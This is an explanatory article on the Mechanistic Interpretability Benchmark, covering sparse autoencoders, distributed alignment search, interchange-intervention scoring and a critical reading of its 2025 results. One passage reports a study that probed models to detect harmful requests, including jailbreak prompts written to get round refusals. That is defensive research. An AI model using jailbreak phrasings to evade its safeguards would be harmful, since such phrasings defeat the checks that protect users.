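# The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark and its finding that sparse autoencoder features locate variables no better than neurons

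## What sparse autoencoders were expected to do, and the first tests, 2023 to early 2025

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), released in April 2025, tests methods that look inside a language model and try to explain how it arrives at its outputs. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) has two tracks. One concerns circuits, the parts of a model and the connections between them that matter most for a task. The other concerns whether and where a model represents a single concept, or causal variable, such as the carried digit when it adds two numbers. On this second track, features from sparse autoencoders, a tool in which the field had invested heavily, located concepts no better than the raw numbers the model computes. A method called distributed alignment search did best.

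### Hidden vectors and superposition

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, each layer computes a long list of numbers called the hidden vector. In most of the work on this question, the vector comes from the residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds its output. Mueller and colleagues call each number in such a vector a neuron, though elsewhere the word often means only the units that follow a non-linear function.

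Interpreting a hidden vector by working out what each neuron stands for mostly fails, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes one neuron in a small language model that was active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), training picks the directions that carry meaning, and these need not match the coordinate axes, which the architecture fixes.

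The superposition hypothesis offers a reason why individual neurons would not match individual features. A network may need to represent more features than it has dimensions, and then there are too few neurons for each feature to have its own. Each feature can instead have its own direction. A space of *d* dimensions holds only *d* directions at right angles to one another, but it holds many more that are almost at right angles, and the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes superposition as the use of these. Because the directions are not exactly at right angles, reading off one feature also picks up a little of the others, which is called interference.

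*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates superposition with three colours represented in two dimensions, by directions 120 degrees apart. If only red is present, at strength 1, reading the vector along the green direction gives −0.5 instead of 0, and a ReLU (a function that sets negative numbers to zero) removes the error. If red and green are both present at strength 1, each reads as 0.5. Superposition therefore works well when few features are active at once. This is plausible for language, because any one sentence involves very few of the things a model can represent. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on synthetic data, for instance with five features and two dimensions, and found that the networks stored extra features in this way when the features were sparse (rarely active). For large models, superposition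 remains a hypothesis, though a widely held one.

### The sparse autoencoder

If superposition holds, someone who wants the model's concepts has to recover the directions from the hidden vectors alone. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network for doing so. Its encoder turns a hidden vector h into a much longer list of feature activations f, and its decoder tries to rebuild h from them:

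f = ReLU(E(h − q) + p)

ĥ = Df + q

Here E and D are matrices, p and q are offset vectors, and training sets all four. Each column of D is a direction in the model's own space, and the matching entry of f gives the amount of that direction present in h. Training minimises, averaged over a very large number of hidden vectors from ordinary text,

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term penalises the reconstruction error, the part of h that the SAE fails to rebuild. The second is the sum of the feature activations, and it pushes most of them to zero. A larger constant λ leaves fewer features active but increases the reconstruction error. Later designs achieve sparsity differently. For example, a top-k SAE keeps only the k largest activations.

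Bricken, Templeton and colleagues applied SAEs to a one-layer language model in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). Anthropic's summary of that work, also titled *Towards monosemanticity*, reports that SAEs decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, and calls these better units of analysis than neurons. Cunningham and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). They added that a complete list of a model's features, each one understandable, might let people guarantee that the model will not deceive them. They called this a dream and presented SAEs as a step towards it.

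The later dispute is largely about a gap in this argument. The training objective does not refer to concepts, or to what the model does with h after computing it. A low loss shows that a few directions at a time are enough to rebuild h approximately, but it does not show that the model itself uses those directions. Nobody has a list of a large model's true features to check them against.

### Starting from the variable

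A rival line of work starts instead with a hypothesis about the steps a model takes, then tests it by swapping values inside the model. Take the prompt "Toronto is a city in the country of". If some part of the hidden vector above "Toronto" carries the country, then replacing that part with the values it takes when the model reads "Tokyo" should change the answer from Canada to Japan. This swap is called an interchange intervention, or activation patching. The input being run is the base, and the input that supplies the new values is the counterfactual.

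Copying the whole vector proves little, because it carries over everything about Tokyo. A more informative test copies only part of the vector and checks that the country changes while, say, the continent does not. But it is hard to know which part to copy, and searching single neurons can fail to find it even when the hypothesis is right.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a network small enough to check by hand. The network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns true only if both are 1. Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and it returns true when the neurons' sum exceeds 1.8. If the first neuron represented the first input, running the network on (0, 1) with that neuron's value copied from a run on (1, 1) should return true. But the copied value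 is 0.60 and the second neuron stays at 0.94, so the sum is 1.54 and the network returns false. The network does return true if the rotation is undone, the first coordinate is replaced with its value from (1, 1), and the result is rotated back, because the first input is encoded along a direction that doesn't line up with either neuron.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such directions by training. Write b for the hidden vector on the base input and c for the one on the counterfactual. DAS replaces b with

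b + Rᵀ(Rc − Rb)

where R is a matrix of k rows, each a direction of length one and all at right angles to each other. The product Rb gives the base vector's coordinates along those k directions, and Rc gives the counterfactual's. The formula puts the second set in place of the first and leaves the rest of b untouched. The language model stays frozen. Gradient descent adjusts only R, over many pairs of inputs, until the output after the swap matches what the hypothesised algorithm predicts.

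Geiger and colleagues tried this on a small network that judges whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, equal or unequal. The swaps DAS found had the predicted effect on up to 100% of training pairs, compared with at most 73% for the whole-neuron alignments they tried. They also ran DAS on networks with random, untrained weights to see how much structure it could produce where none had been learned. It produced none in small networks, but accuracy rose above chance when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, so high scores in very wide layers need to be interpreted with some care.

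Researchers train DAS on the variable they want to locate, but they train an SAE with no information about that variable, so DAS is almost certain to locate it better. Comparing SAE features with neurons is more informative, because neither is trained to match the variable. However, DAS can only look for variables researchers already have in mind, and it needs a separate set of input pairs for each one.

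### The causal tests of 2024

Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, compared neurons, DAS and four public SAEs on the same task. They chose 40 cities for which GPT-2 small, an old and weak model, gives the right country and continent when the prompt includes five worked examples. For each kind of feature, they trained a mask that selects which features to swap to change a city's country but not its continent, or its continent but not its country. The 40 cities gave 1,600 pairs for each of these two aims, with a fifth held out for testing. The score is the average of the accuracy on changing the intended attribute and the accuracy on preserving the other.

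| Features | Layer 1: change country / change continent | Layer 5: change country / change continent |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94 / 96 | 94 / 96 |
| Neurons | 71 / 72 | 73 / 72 |
| OpenAI SAE (top-k) | 73 / 73 | 70 / 70 |
| Bloom SAE (standard design) | 43 / 45 | 64 / 62 |
| Apollo SAE (end-to-end) | 54 / 52 | 44 / 39 |
| Apollo SAE (end-to-end, with later layers) | 59 / 57 | 44 / 40 |

Three of the four SAEs scored well below neurons, and the fourth roughly tied with them. The neurons' score of 72 also overstates how well they separated the two facts. With the country as target, the mask at layer 1 swapped 89% of the neurons, which gave the intended country 96% of the time but kept the right continent only 46% of the time. With the continent as target, it swapped 12% of the neurons, which kept the country 97% of the time but changed the continent as intended only 48% of the time. In effect,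 the mask swapped nearly everything or nearly nothing. An SAE that scores no higher than neurons has therefore failed to beat a baseline with almost no separation, although the DAS scores show that separate directions for the two facts existed.

Some of the damage may come from errors in the SAEs' reconstructions rather than from their features. When Chaudhary and Geiger replaced the layer 1 vector with the SAE's reconstruction and swapped nothing, the model kept 95% of its correct answers about cities with the OpenAI SAE but only about half with the Bloom SAE. The link between reconstruction and swap scores is loose, though, since one of the Apollo SAEs outscored Bloom's on the swaps even though its reconstruction wiped out nearly all the correct answers at that layer. MIB later added the reconstruction error back during its SAE tests, which removes most of this worry. The best of the four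 SAEs also had the most recent design, so the study left open the possibility that better SAEs would do better.

Results on a different task were more favorable to SAEs. In indirect object identification, a model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary". Makelov (2024) reported in *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task* that editing the model's internal representation of such a sentence with SAE features worked about as well as using features built with full knowledge of the task.

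Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) give a fuller account in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. They described each sentence by three attributes: the name to be predicted, the repeated name, and which comes first. Their supervised feature for "the answer is Mary" was the average activation over all sentences where that holds, minus the overall average. They edited a sentence's activations by subtracting one supervised feature and adding another, then did the same with SAE features. An edit counted as accurate if the model predicted the same next token as it did with activations from a sentence that had actually been changed. Standard SAEs did markedly worse than the supervised features, but gated SAEs (a variant that computes separately whether a feature is on and how strongly) and especially top-k SAEs were competitive.

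Makelov and colleagues trained the successful SAEs on sentences from the task itself, and set the top-k version to three active features, the same number as the attributes. In the setting where these SAEs did best, a search picked the features for each edit by how close they brought the activation to its target. Standard SAEs trained on general web text did worse. The result shows that sparse features can capture a task's variables under favourable conditions, but it is much weaker evidence that an SAE trained once on general text will contain those variables.

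### Probing, and Google DeepMind's change of course

Two studies in early 2025 addressed an easier question, whether SAE features help in reading information out of a hidden vector. They did not check whether the model uses that information. They used probes, which are simple classifiers that take the vector and predict, for example, whether a headline made the front page.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no datasets and ran them through Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with public SAEs. They compared SAE probes, which used the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes, with five ordinary methods, including logistic regression, applied to the raw activation vector. To imitate a working researcher, they picked the method that did best on validation data for each dataset, then checked whether adding SAE probes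 to the options improved results on the test data. With plentiful, balanced data, an SAE probe was chosen for 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered test performance.

Researchers had not expected much from SAEs in that easy case. They hoped that probes using a handful of meaningful features would resist overfitting when training data were scarce, imbalanced or mislabelled, or when test data differed from the training data. SAE probes gave no meaningful gain in any of these conditions. For example, a feature that seemed to detect mentions of living rooms scored 0.99 on English sentences, where 0.5 is chance, but only 0.64 on French ones, because it detected the English phrase.

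Kantamneni and colleagues also showed how an earlier result favouring SAEs could have come from an unequal comparison. SAE probes that read only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. Pooling SAE features over all tokens raised this to 19.6% while the baselines still read only one token, but the figure fell to 8.7% once the baselines could pool too. One finding did favour SAEs. In a grammar dataset with many wrong labels, a single SAE feature identified the mislabelled sentences considerably better than logistic regression did. Kantamneni and colleagues also cautioned that weak probing results are only indirect evidence against SAEs, because even a perfect list of the model's features might help a probe only a little.

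In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reported a test closer to practical safety work, detecting users who want help with something harmful. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on different datasets with jailbreaks (phrasings meant to get round a model's refusals) absent from the training prompts. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect even on these new datasets. A single SAE feature was not enough to fit the training data. Around 20 features were enough, and they worked well on similar prompts but distinctly worse on the new ones. Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed about half the gap. Linear probes given only the SAE's reconstruction also did worse on the new prompts, which suggests that some of the relevant information was in the reconstruction error.

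The team announced that it would give fundamental SAE research a lower priority. It said the probing result alone would not have led to this decision. It gave more weight to negative results elsewhere on probing, removing knowledge from models and steering them, and to the shortage of clear wins over simple baselines after so much investment. It kept SAEs as a tool for exploration, having used them to spot formatting quirks in its own data that would have misled the probes. Smith and colleagues also said they did not know why the SAEs had done worse. A probe's accuracy does not show whether the model lacks a single concept of harmful intent, in which case the SAE worked as intended and the linear probe combined many smaller concepts, or has one that the SAE missed.

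## How the benchmark tests whether a method has found a variable

A probe can show that a hidden vector contains some information. To learn whether the model uses that information, researchers have to change the vector and see how the output changes. Earlier studies that did this with SAEs each covered a single task and used their own measure of success, so their results are hard to compare. Mueller and colleagues built MIB to compare methods using the same tasks, models and scores, because new methods were appearing faster than anyone could establish whether they improved on the old ones.

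The benchmark's two tracks share four tasks. Two of them, indirect object identification and arithmetic, were already popular with interpretability researchers. The other two, a simple multiple-choice task and a set of school science questions called ARC, had received much less attention. The causal variable track adds a fifth task on facts about cities. The language models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Mueller and colleagues concentrated on combinations of model and task where the model gets at least 75% of the answers right, since a model that mostly fails at a task may have no mechanism for it worth finding.

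Each track has a public leaderboard. The organisers publish training, validation and test data but keep a second test set private. Participants upload their trained method, and the organisers run it on the private data. For indirect object identification, the private set uses names and objects that appear nowhere in the public training and test sets, so a method that has only fitted particular names should do badly on it. BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, ran a competition on MIB later in 2025. Its rules, given in *Shared Task* (2025), allowed two submissions a week, which limits how far anyone can use the private scores to tune a method.

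The circuit track scores methods that rank a model's components, or the connections between them, by their importance for a task. The evaluation keeps only the top-ranked part, replaces all other values with those from a counterfactual input, and measures how strongly the model's output still favors the right answer. It repeats this at nine circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the connections. One score measures how well the circuits perform the task, and a second measures how closely they match the full model's behavior, including its failures. The track also includes a fifth model, trained to contain a known circuit, so rankings can be checked directly. Mueller and colleagues found that the best methods were attribution methods, which use gradients to estimate how much each connection matters, and methods that learn a mask over the connections.

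### Swapping a variable and checking the answer

The causal variable track starts from an algorithm that could solve the task. For two-digit addition, the algorithm adds the ones digits, carries a 1 if the result is 10 or more, and adds the carry to the tens digits. The carry is the causal variable, and the track tests whether some part of a hidden vector in the language model plays the same role.

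Anyone who submits an answer supplies a location in the model (a layer and a token position), a featurizer, and a list of features. The featurizer is a function F that rewrites the hidden vector in new coordinates, the features, and that an inverse function F⁻¹ can undo. The listed features are the ones that supposedly stand for the carry. With b and c again for the hidden vectors on the base and counterfactual inputs, the test runs as follows:

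1. Run the model on the counterfactual input and compute F(c).
2. Run the model on the base input as far as the same location and compute F(b).
3. Overwrite the listed features in F(b) with their values from F(c), convert the result back with F⁻¹, and let the model finish.
4. Make the corresponding swap in the algorithm, and compare the two outputs.

The MIB paper gives an example with 17 + 25 as the base and 30 + 47 as the counterfactual. In the base, 7 + 5 makes 12, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. In the counterfactual, 0 + 7 makes 7, so the carry is 0. If the algorithm adds 17 and 25 with the carry set to 0, the ones digit is still 2 but the tens digit is 1 + 2 = 3, and the output is 32. The swap succeeds on this pair if the language model also outputs 32. If the model still outputs 42, the swap failed to change the carry. If it outputs 77, the sum of 30 and 47, the swap transferred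 the whole calculation, not only the carry.

For a base input x and a counterfactual input x′, write H(x, x′) for the algorithm's output after the swap and N(x, x′) for the language model's. Over n pairs, the score is

accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[N(xᵢ, x′ᵢ) = H(xᵢ, x′ᵢ)]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the outputs match and 0 if they don't. This is interchange intervention accuracy. It comes from the theory of causal abstraction, which Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues set out in *Causal Abstraction* (2025), and which treats an explanation of a model as a simpler algorithm that stays faithful to the model's inner workings.

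A low score can mean either that the method found the wrong features or that the model doesn't use the variable, for instance because it adds numbers without using a carry. A difference in score between two methods still gives some information about their features, because all methods are tested against the same algorithm on the same model. A high score is evidence that the model has the variable, but not proof. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, warn that a very flexible non-linear featurizer can find almost any feature, including ones that are not in the model.

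### The tasks and their variables

The datasets differ enormously in size, as the figures from Arad and colleagues show.

| Task | Typical prompt | Variables | Training inputs | Inputs in each test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice (synthetic) | "A box is brown. What color is a box?", with four options | position of the right option; its letter | 110 | 50 |
| ARC Easy | a school science question with four options | position of the right option; its letter | 2,251 | 1,188 |
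| Addition | "What is the sum of 13 and 25?" | carry | 34,400 | 1,000 |
| RAVEL | "Paris is on the continent of" | country, continent and language of a city | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Indirect object identification | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" | position and token of the subject | 10,000 | 1,000 |

In the two multiple-choice tasks, the algorithm first finds the correct option's position in the list and then looks up the letter next to it. One task uses synthetic questions that contain their own answers, so it requires no outside knowledge. The other, ARC Easy, requires some knowledge of science.

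The city task comes from *RAVEL* (2024), an earlier benchmark that compared five families of methods on Llama2-7B and got the best results from a version of DAS. The algorithm stores a city's country, continent and language as three separate variables and outputs whichever one completes the prompt. For example, the base might be "Paris is on the continent of" and the counterfactual might be about Tokyo. Swapping in Tokyo's continent should change the answer to Asia, while swapping in its country should leave the answer as Europe, even though no real city is in both Japan and Europe. A model could easily store the country and continent together, and a method passes only if it can change each without changing the other.

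Indirect object identification is tested differently. The algorithm identifies the name to avoid from two signals: the repeated name itself (the subject), and whether it came first or second in the opening clause. Either signal alone can push the model towards Mary, so swapping one may weaken the model's preference without changing its answer. The algorithm therefore predicts the gap between the model's scores for the two names as a constant plus a contribution from each signal. The test measures the squared error between the predicted and actual gaps, so lower is better, unlike in the other tasks.

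### Why the choice of pairs matters

A method can pass without finding the variable if the pair of inputs is badly chosen. If the base is still 17 + 25 but the counterfactual is 10 + 22, the counterfactual's carry is 0, so the algorithm again predicts 32. But 32 is also the answer to 10 + 22, so a method would also pass by copying the entire hidden vector from a point where the model has already computed the answer. If the counterfactual is instead 48 + 16, its carry is 1, the same as the base's, so the predicted output remains 42 and a swap that does nothing will pass. This second pair can still catch a swap that copies too much, because copying the whole answer would give 64.

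Multiple choice has a subtler version of the problem. With the usual labels, each position always has the same letter, so the fourth option is always D. If the right option is fourth in the base and second in the counterfactual, the predicted answer is B whichever variable is swapped. MIB distinguishes the two variables by using counterfactuals whose options have other letters. If the counterfactual's options are K, P, S and V, and the second is right, the predicted answer is B when the position is swapped, because B is the second letter in the base's list, and P when the letter is swapped.

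The same reasoning applies to the names. Compared with the sentence in the table, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave an apple to" changes the subject's position but keeps its name, and "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave an apple to" changes the name but keeps the position. Both kinds are needed to tell whether a set of features carries the name, the position or both, so MIB uses several sets of counterfactuals and averages over them.

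### The five baselines

Mueller and colleagues ran five methods of their own, to give later submissions something to beat.

| Method | Where the features come from | What training on the task decides |
|---|---|---|
| Full vector | no featurizer | nothing |
| Neurons with a mask | the hidden vector's own dimensions | which neurons to swap |
| Principal components with a mask | the directions along which hidden vectors vary most | which components to swap |
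| SAE features with a mask | a dictionary trained without labels | which features to swap |
| DAS | directions learned for the variable | the directions themselves |

The full-vector baseline copies everything at the chosen location. It is a weak baseline for a variable like the carry but a strong one for the answer letter. Late in the model, the vector above the last token may contain little besides the answer letter that affects the output, in which case copying the whole vector has exactly the predicted effect. A learned method has to score higher than this baseline to show that it has separated the variable from the rest of the vector.

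The middle three methods differ only in their featurizers, and all of them choose features in the same way. Each feature gets a number between 0 and 1, and m is the list of these numbers. During training, the hidden vector on the base input becomes

F⁻¹((1 − m) ⊙ F(b) + m ⊙ F(c)), with m = σ(l/T)

where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. A feature with m = 0 keeps its base value, a feature with m = 1 takes its counterfactual value, and anything in between gives a blend. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, which lets gradient descent adjust the underlying list l freely. Lowering the temperature T during training pushes the entries of m towards 0 or 1, and for the test each becomes exactly one or the other. Training adjusts l to minimise

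−log P(H(x, x′)), averaged over the training pairs,

where P is the probability that the language model, after the swap, gives to the output the algorithm predicts. The language model and the featurizer both stay frozen. This is mask learning, which the MIB paper abbreviates to DBM and expands both as desiderata-based and as differential binary masking. Chaudhary and Geiger had used masks in the same way to compare SAEs with neurons in GPT-2 small.

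The SAE entry in MIB is partly supervised. The SAE learns its dictionary without labels for variables such as carries or continents, but labelled pairs are then used to fit a mask that selects whichever features work. SAEs therefore get more help than they would in the use many researchers hoped for, where someone reads through the features without a hypothesis and discovers the model's concepts. MIB's test is easier because it only checks whether any subset of the features carries the variable but not other information. Neurons and principal components get the same help, so MIB compares the three as coordinate systems.

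DAS has an advantage over the masks because it trains the directions themselves. Its score measures how well a linear method can do when it can use any direction, and the gap between DAS and the masks shows how much performance is lost by choosing from a fixed list of directions.

### Settings that affect the comparison

Mueller and colleagues used two public sets of SAEs: Gemma Scope, which Google DeepMind trained for the Gemma 2 models, and Llama Scope, which a group centred on Fudan University trained for Llama-3.1 8B. Both are newer and much larger efforts than the SAEs for GPT-2 small, and both were trained on general text, whereas Makelov and colleagues trained theirs on sentences from the task. A researcher choosing SAEs in early 2025 would probably have used these. The multiple-choice results for Qwen have no SAE entry.

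MIB computes the SAE's reconstruction error on the base input and adds it back after the swap, so that the imperfect reconstruction doesn't disturb the model. If the mask selects no features, the model gets its original vector and behaves normally.

The drawback is that information in the error cannot move from one input to the other. Suppose the model represents a carry as a value of 2 along some direction and no carry as 0, but the SAE reconstructs these values as 0.5 and 0. In the base, 17 + 25, the value of 2 is then made up of 0.5 from the features and 1.5 of error. In the counterfactual, 30 + 47, both parts are 0. Swapping every SAE feature replaces the 0.5 with 0 but leaves the base's error in place, so the total is 1.5. If the model treats any value above 1 as a carry, it will still answer 42, whichever mask is used. Swapping the neurons would instead bring the value down to 0.

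Leaving out the counterfactual's reconstruction error seems a reasonable way to test SAE features, because copying it would transfer information that no feature represents. With every feature selected, copying the error too would amount to swapping the full vector. But leaving it out means that a mask over SAE features can't match the full-vector baseline, which scores well on some variables, by selecting everything, as a mask over neurons or a complete set of principal components can. A low SAE score may therefore mean that the features mix the variable with other things, or that the SAE's reconstruction omits part of the variable.

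The mask objective has no regularisation term, so it does not penalise a mask for selecting many features. According to its abstract, MIB favours methods that recover variables "precisely and concisely", but accuracy on this track does not depend on how many features a method swaps. An SAE that put the carry in a single readable feature would score no higher than a mask over a thousand neurons that had the same effect. The score therefore leaves out the main attraction of SAEs, their sparse, readable features. Without a penalty, larger masks are also freer to overfit. Even the smallest Gemma Scope dictionaries have about 16,000 features per layer, against 2,304 neurons in Gemma-2 2B's residual stream, and the synthetic multiple-choice task has 110 training inputs.

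With DAS, the researcher must fix the number of directions in advance. Mueller and colleagues used settings from 16 dimensions up to half the residual stream, which would be 1,152 dimensions in Gemma-2 2B and 2,048 in Llama-3.1 8B. A successful swap of 16 dimensions locates the variable in a small part of the hidden vector, whereas a successful swap of half the space shows only that the other half can stay unchanged. Training also adjusts far more values at the larger setting. For Gemma, the matrix R would have about 2.7 million entries, compared with 2,304 for a mask over neurons. Testing on unseen pairs guards against memorisation, but any comparison between DAS and the masks should still account for the number of learned values.

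The last choice is where in the model to look for the variable. A model may represent the position of the right option at one token in its early layers and at another in later layers, so Mueller and colleagues searched a few token positions at each layer. They reported two scores for each method, the average over all layers and the score at the best single layer, and two methods can tie on one but differ widely on the other. The average includes layers where no method could do well because the model has not yet computed the variable or no longer uses it. The best-layer score addresses the more natural question of whether a method can find the variable anywhere, but it doesn't measure how reliably the method works at other layers.

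## What the 2025 scores show, and how far they can be trusted

The table gives the scores that Mueller and colleagues published for every task they evaluated by interchange intervention accuracy. Each cell shows the mean score across layers, in percent, followed by the best layer's score in brackets. Neurons, principal components and SAE features all use a learned mask.

| Task, model | Variable | DAS | Neurons | Principal components | SAE features | Full vector |
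|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy, Gemma-2 | letter | 88 (94) | 82 (99) | 78 (98) | 70 (89) | 63 (100) |
| | position | 76 (88) | 63 (80) | 64 (81) | 54 (70) | 43 (74) |
| ARC Easy, Llama-3.1 | letter | 88 (99) | 85 (100) | 84 (100) | 74 (94) | 68 (100) |
| | position | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 72 (83) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| Multiple choice, Gemma-2 | letter | 95 (97) | 84 (99) | 57 (96) | 73 (90) | 61 (100) |
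| | position | 77 (93) | 63 (84) | 52 (81) | 51 (65) | 44 (77) |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 | letter | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 65 (99) | 80 (99) | 77 (100) |
| | position | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | letter | 86 (95) | 46 (94) | 22 (76) | – | 35 (99) |
| | position | 78 (100) | 60 (99) | 54 (100) | – | 49 (99) |
| RAVEL, Gemma-2 | continent | 75 (85) | 66 (71) | 63 (70) | 64 (72) | 48 (62) |
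| | country | 57 (67) | 53 (65) | 47 (53) | 49 (56) | 49 (57) |
| | language | 62 (70) | 54 (58) | 50 (56) | 53 (59) | 45 (56) |
| RAVEL, Llama-3.1 | continent | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 62 (74) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| | country | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 48 (54) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
| | language | 63 (70) | 58 (64) | 53 (57) | 55 (57) | 47 (57) |
| Addition, Gemma-2 | carry | 31 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 32 (44) | 29 (35) |
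| Addition, Llama-3.1 | carry | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

### SAE features against neurons

Sixteen rows have a score for both SAE features and neurons. Averaged across layers, SAE features score lower in all sixteen, by 1 to 14 points. At the best layer, they score lower in thirteen rows and one point higher in the other three (the carry, the continent and the language, all in Gemma-2). The abstract's statement that SAE features "are not better than neurons" is, if anything, an understatement.

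The gap between neurons and SAE features depends on the task. It averages about 10 points on the two multiple-choice tasks, where some of the widest gaps are for the position of the right option. For example, the layer mean for position on ARC Easy in Llama-3.1 is 69 with neurons and 55 with SAE features, and the best-layer scores on the synthetic questions in Gemma-2 are 84 and 65, respectively. The layer means differ by 1 to 4 points on RAVEL. For the carry, they differ by 1 point in Gemma-2 and 9 in Llama-3.1.

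The smallest differences may be noise. Mueller and colleagues give no error bars, and a score near 65% on 1,000 test pairs has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so a one-point lead in either direction means little. Sixteen losses out of sixteen are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the rows are not independent. They cover two models and four tasks, two of which test the same algorithm on different questions. Mueller and colleagues ran no SAEs on Qwen-2.5 or on indirect object identification. The large gaps on multiple choice are harder to dismiss, since they appear in both models and on both sets of questions.

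The narrow gaps on RAVEL don't show that SAEs nearly succeeded either. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026), which proposes a faster way to search a model for variables, objects to averaging pairs where the output should change with pairs where it should stay the same. A method that has found nothing still gets the second kind right. The effect on MIB scores varies by task. On RAVEL, half the base prompts ask about an attribute other than the one being swapped, so a swap that does nothing scores about 50. The same swap would score about 33 on the position of the correct option, about 25 on the carry, and close to 0 on the letter.

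On RAVEL, the layer means are 53 to 68 for neurons and 49 to 64 for SAE features, which are poor scores given a floor of 50. The two methods score alike there mostly because neither separates a city's attributes well. DAS does better, but its layer means for the country attribute are only 57 and 58.

### Where the paper's summaries and its table differ

Mueller and colleagues write that DAS "consistently achieves the best results". When scores are averaged across layers, this holds in 17 of the 18 rows, all except the carry variable in Gemma-2. At the best layer, another method beats DAS in five rows. In three of those, neurons beat DAS on the letter variable, by 99 to 94 and 100 to 99 on ARC Easy, and by 99 to 97 on the synthetic questions in Gemma-2.

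These defeats matter little because copying the whole vector late in the model is enough to transfer the letter, so a mask that selects nearly every neuron will do almost as well. DAS was limited to half the dimensions for this variable. Its results for the position of the right option are more impressive, because it used just 16 directions and still beat the neurons' layer mean by 5 to 18 points.

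DAS also had the lowest error on indirect object identification, where Mueller and colleagues tested the outputs of four attention heads in GPT-2 small. Its squared error for the subject's position was 2.20, barely below the 2.22 for neurons, and its error for the subject's name was 2.08, compared with 2.35 for neurons. The best choice of whole heads had errors of 2.45 and 2.82. All these errors are large relative to the effects the algorithm predicts. A squared error of 2.08 means a typical miss of about 1.4 in the gap between the two names' scores, and the algorithm predicts that changing the subject's name will move that gap by only 1.5. Some of the miss may come from differences between sentences that the algorithm ignores, but these scores are weak evidence that any method has isolated the name.

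The paper's description of SAEs is harsher than the scores in its table support. Mueller and colleagues call masks over SAE features the worst method "across the board" apart from the full vector, and mention the synthetic multiple-choice task as an exception. But on layer means, SAE features beat principal components in ten of the sixteen rows, including all six on RAVEL, and their averages across all rows are almost identical (57.5 and 57.3). Principal components do better at the best layer, where they lead in nine rows, trail in four and tie in three. Their clearest advantage is on ARC Easy, where their layer means are 8 to 17 points higher.

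No method clearly finds the carry. In Gemma-2, every layer mean lies between 29 and 33, which Mueller and colleagues call chance. In Llama-3.1, DAS reaches 54 on average and 65 at its best layer, but these scores probably overstate what it found. In half the test pairs, such as 17 + 75 with 11 + 71 as the counterfactual, the predicted output (82) is also the counterfactual's answer, so copying that answer's tens digit is enough to pass. On pairs like this, DAS seemed to find the carry in the middle layers, above the last token. On random pairs, where the counterfactual's answer does not reveal the carry, Mueller and colleagues saw "a total failure".

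"MIB: A Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark" suggests that these models may have no carry variable, or may store it in a form that no linear method can isolate. It also attributes the difference between the models to tokenization, because Llama-3.1 reads a two-digit number as one token and Gemma-2 reads it digit by digit. If the variable is absent, the two carry rows cannot show which featurizer is better at finding variables, and the comparison of SAE features with neurons depends on the other fourteen rows.

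### How good the SAE baseline was

Mueller and colleagues concede that they did not search exhaustively for good training settings for any baseline, and that the models may not implement the algorithms being tested. They also suspect that using roughly 100 training examples in the synthetic multiple-choice task produced poor principal components. They do not discuss whether their choices disadvantaged SAEs, but their settings and scores give some indication.

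The training schedule probably suited neurons better than SAE features. Except on indirect object identification, every method had the same learning rate. On the synthetic questions, training made eight passes over about 300 pairs of inputs in batches of 64, or roughly 40 updates. In Gemma-2, those updates had to set a mask with far more entries for the SAE than for the neurons. Most SAE features are also inactive on both inputs in a pair, and the pair then gives no training signal for their mask entries, whereas nearly every neuron's activation differs between any two inputs.

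However, lack of data is probably not the main problem. ARC Easy had about 9,000 training pairs, yet the SAE features' average deficit was slightly larger there than on the synthetic questions (11.5 points against 9). For the letter in Gemma-2, the layer mean for principal components rose from 57 on the synthetic questions to 78 on ARC Easy, as one would expect if lack of data had been holding them back. The mean for SAE features fell from 73 to 70.

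The reconstruction error, which stays with the base input during the swap, is a more likely explanation. In all eight multiple-choice rows with an SAE score, SAE features at their best layer score 1 to 12 points below the full vector at its best layer. Neurons are never more than 1 point below it. If the SAE features only mixed the variable with other information, selecting all of them would match the full vector, so mixing alone can't explain the shortfall. Either the error contains part of the variable, or training failed to find masks that would have worked. Missing information would be a fault in these SAEs, though a different one from mixing, while badly trained masks would be a fault in the comparison.

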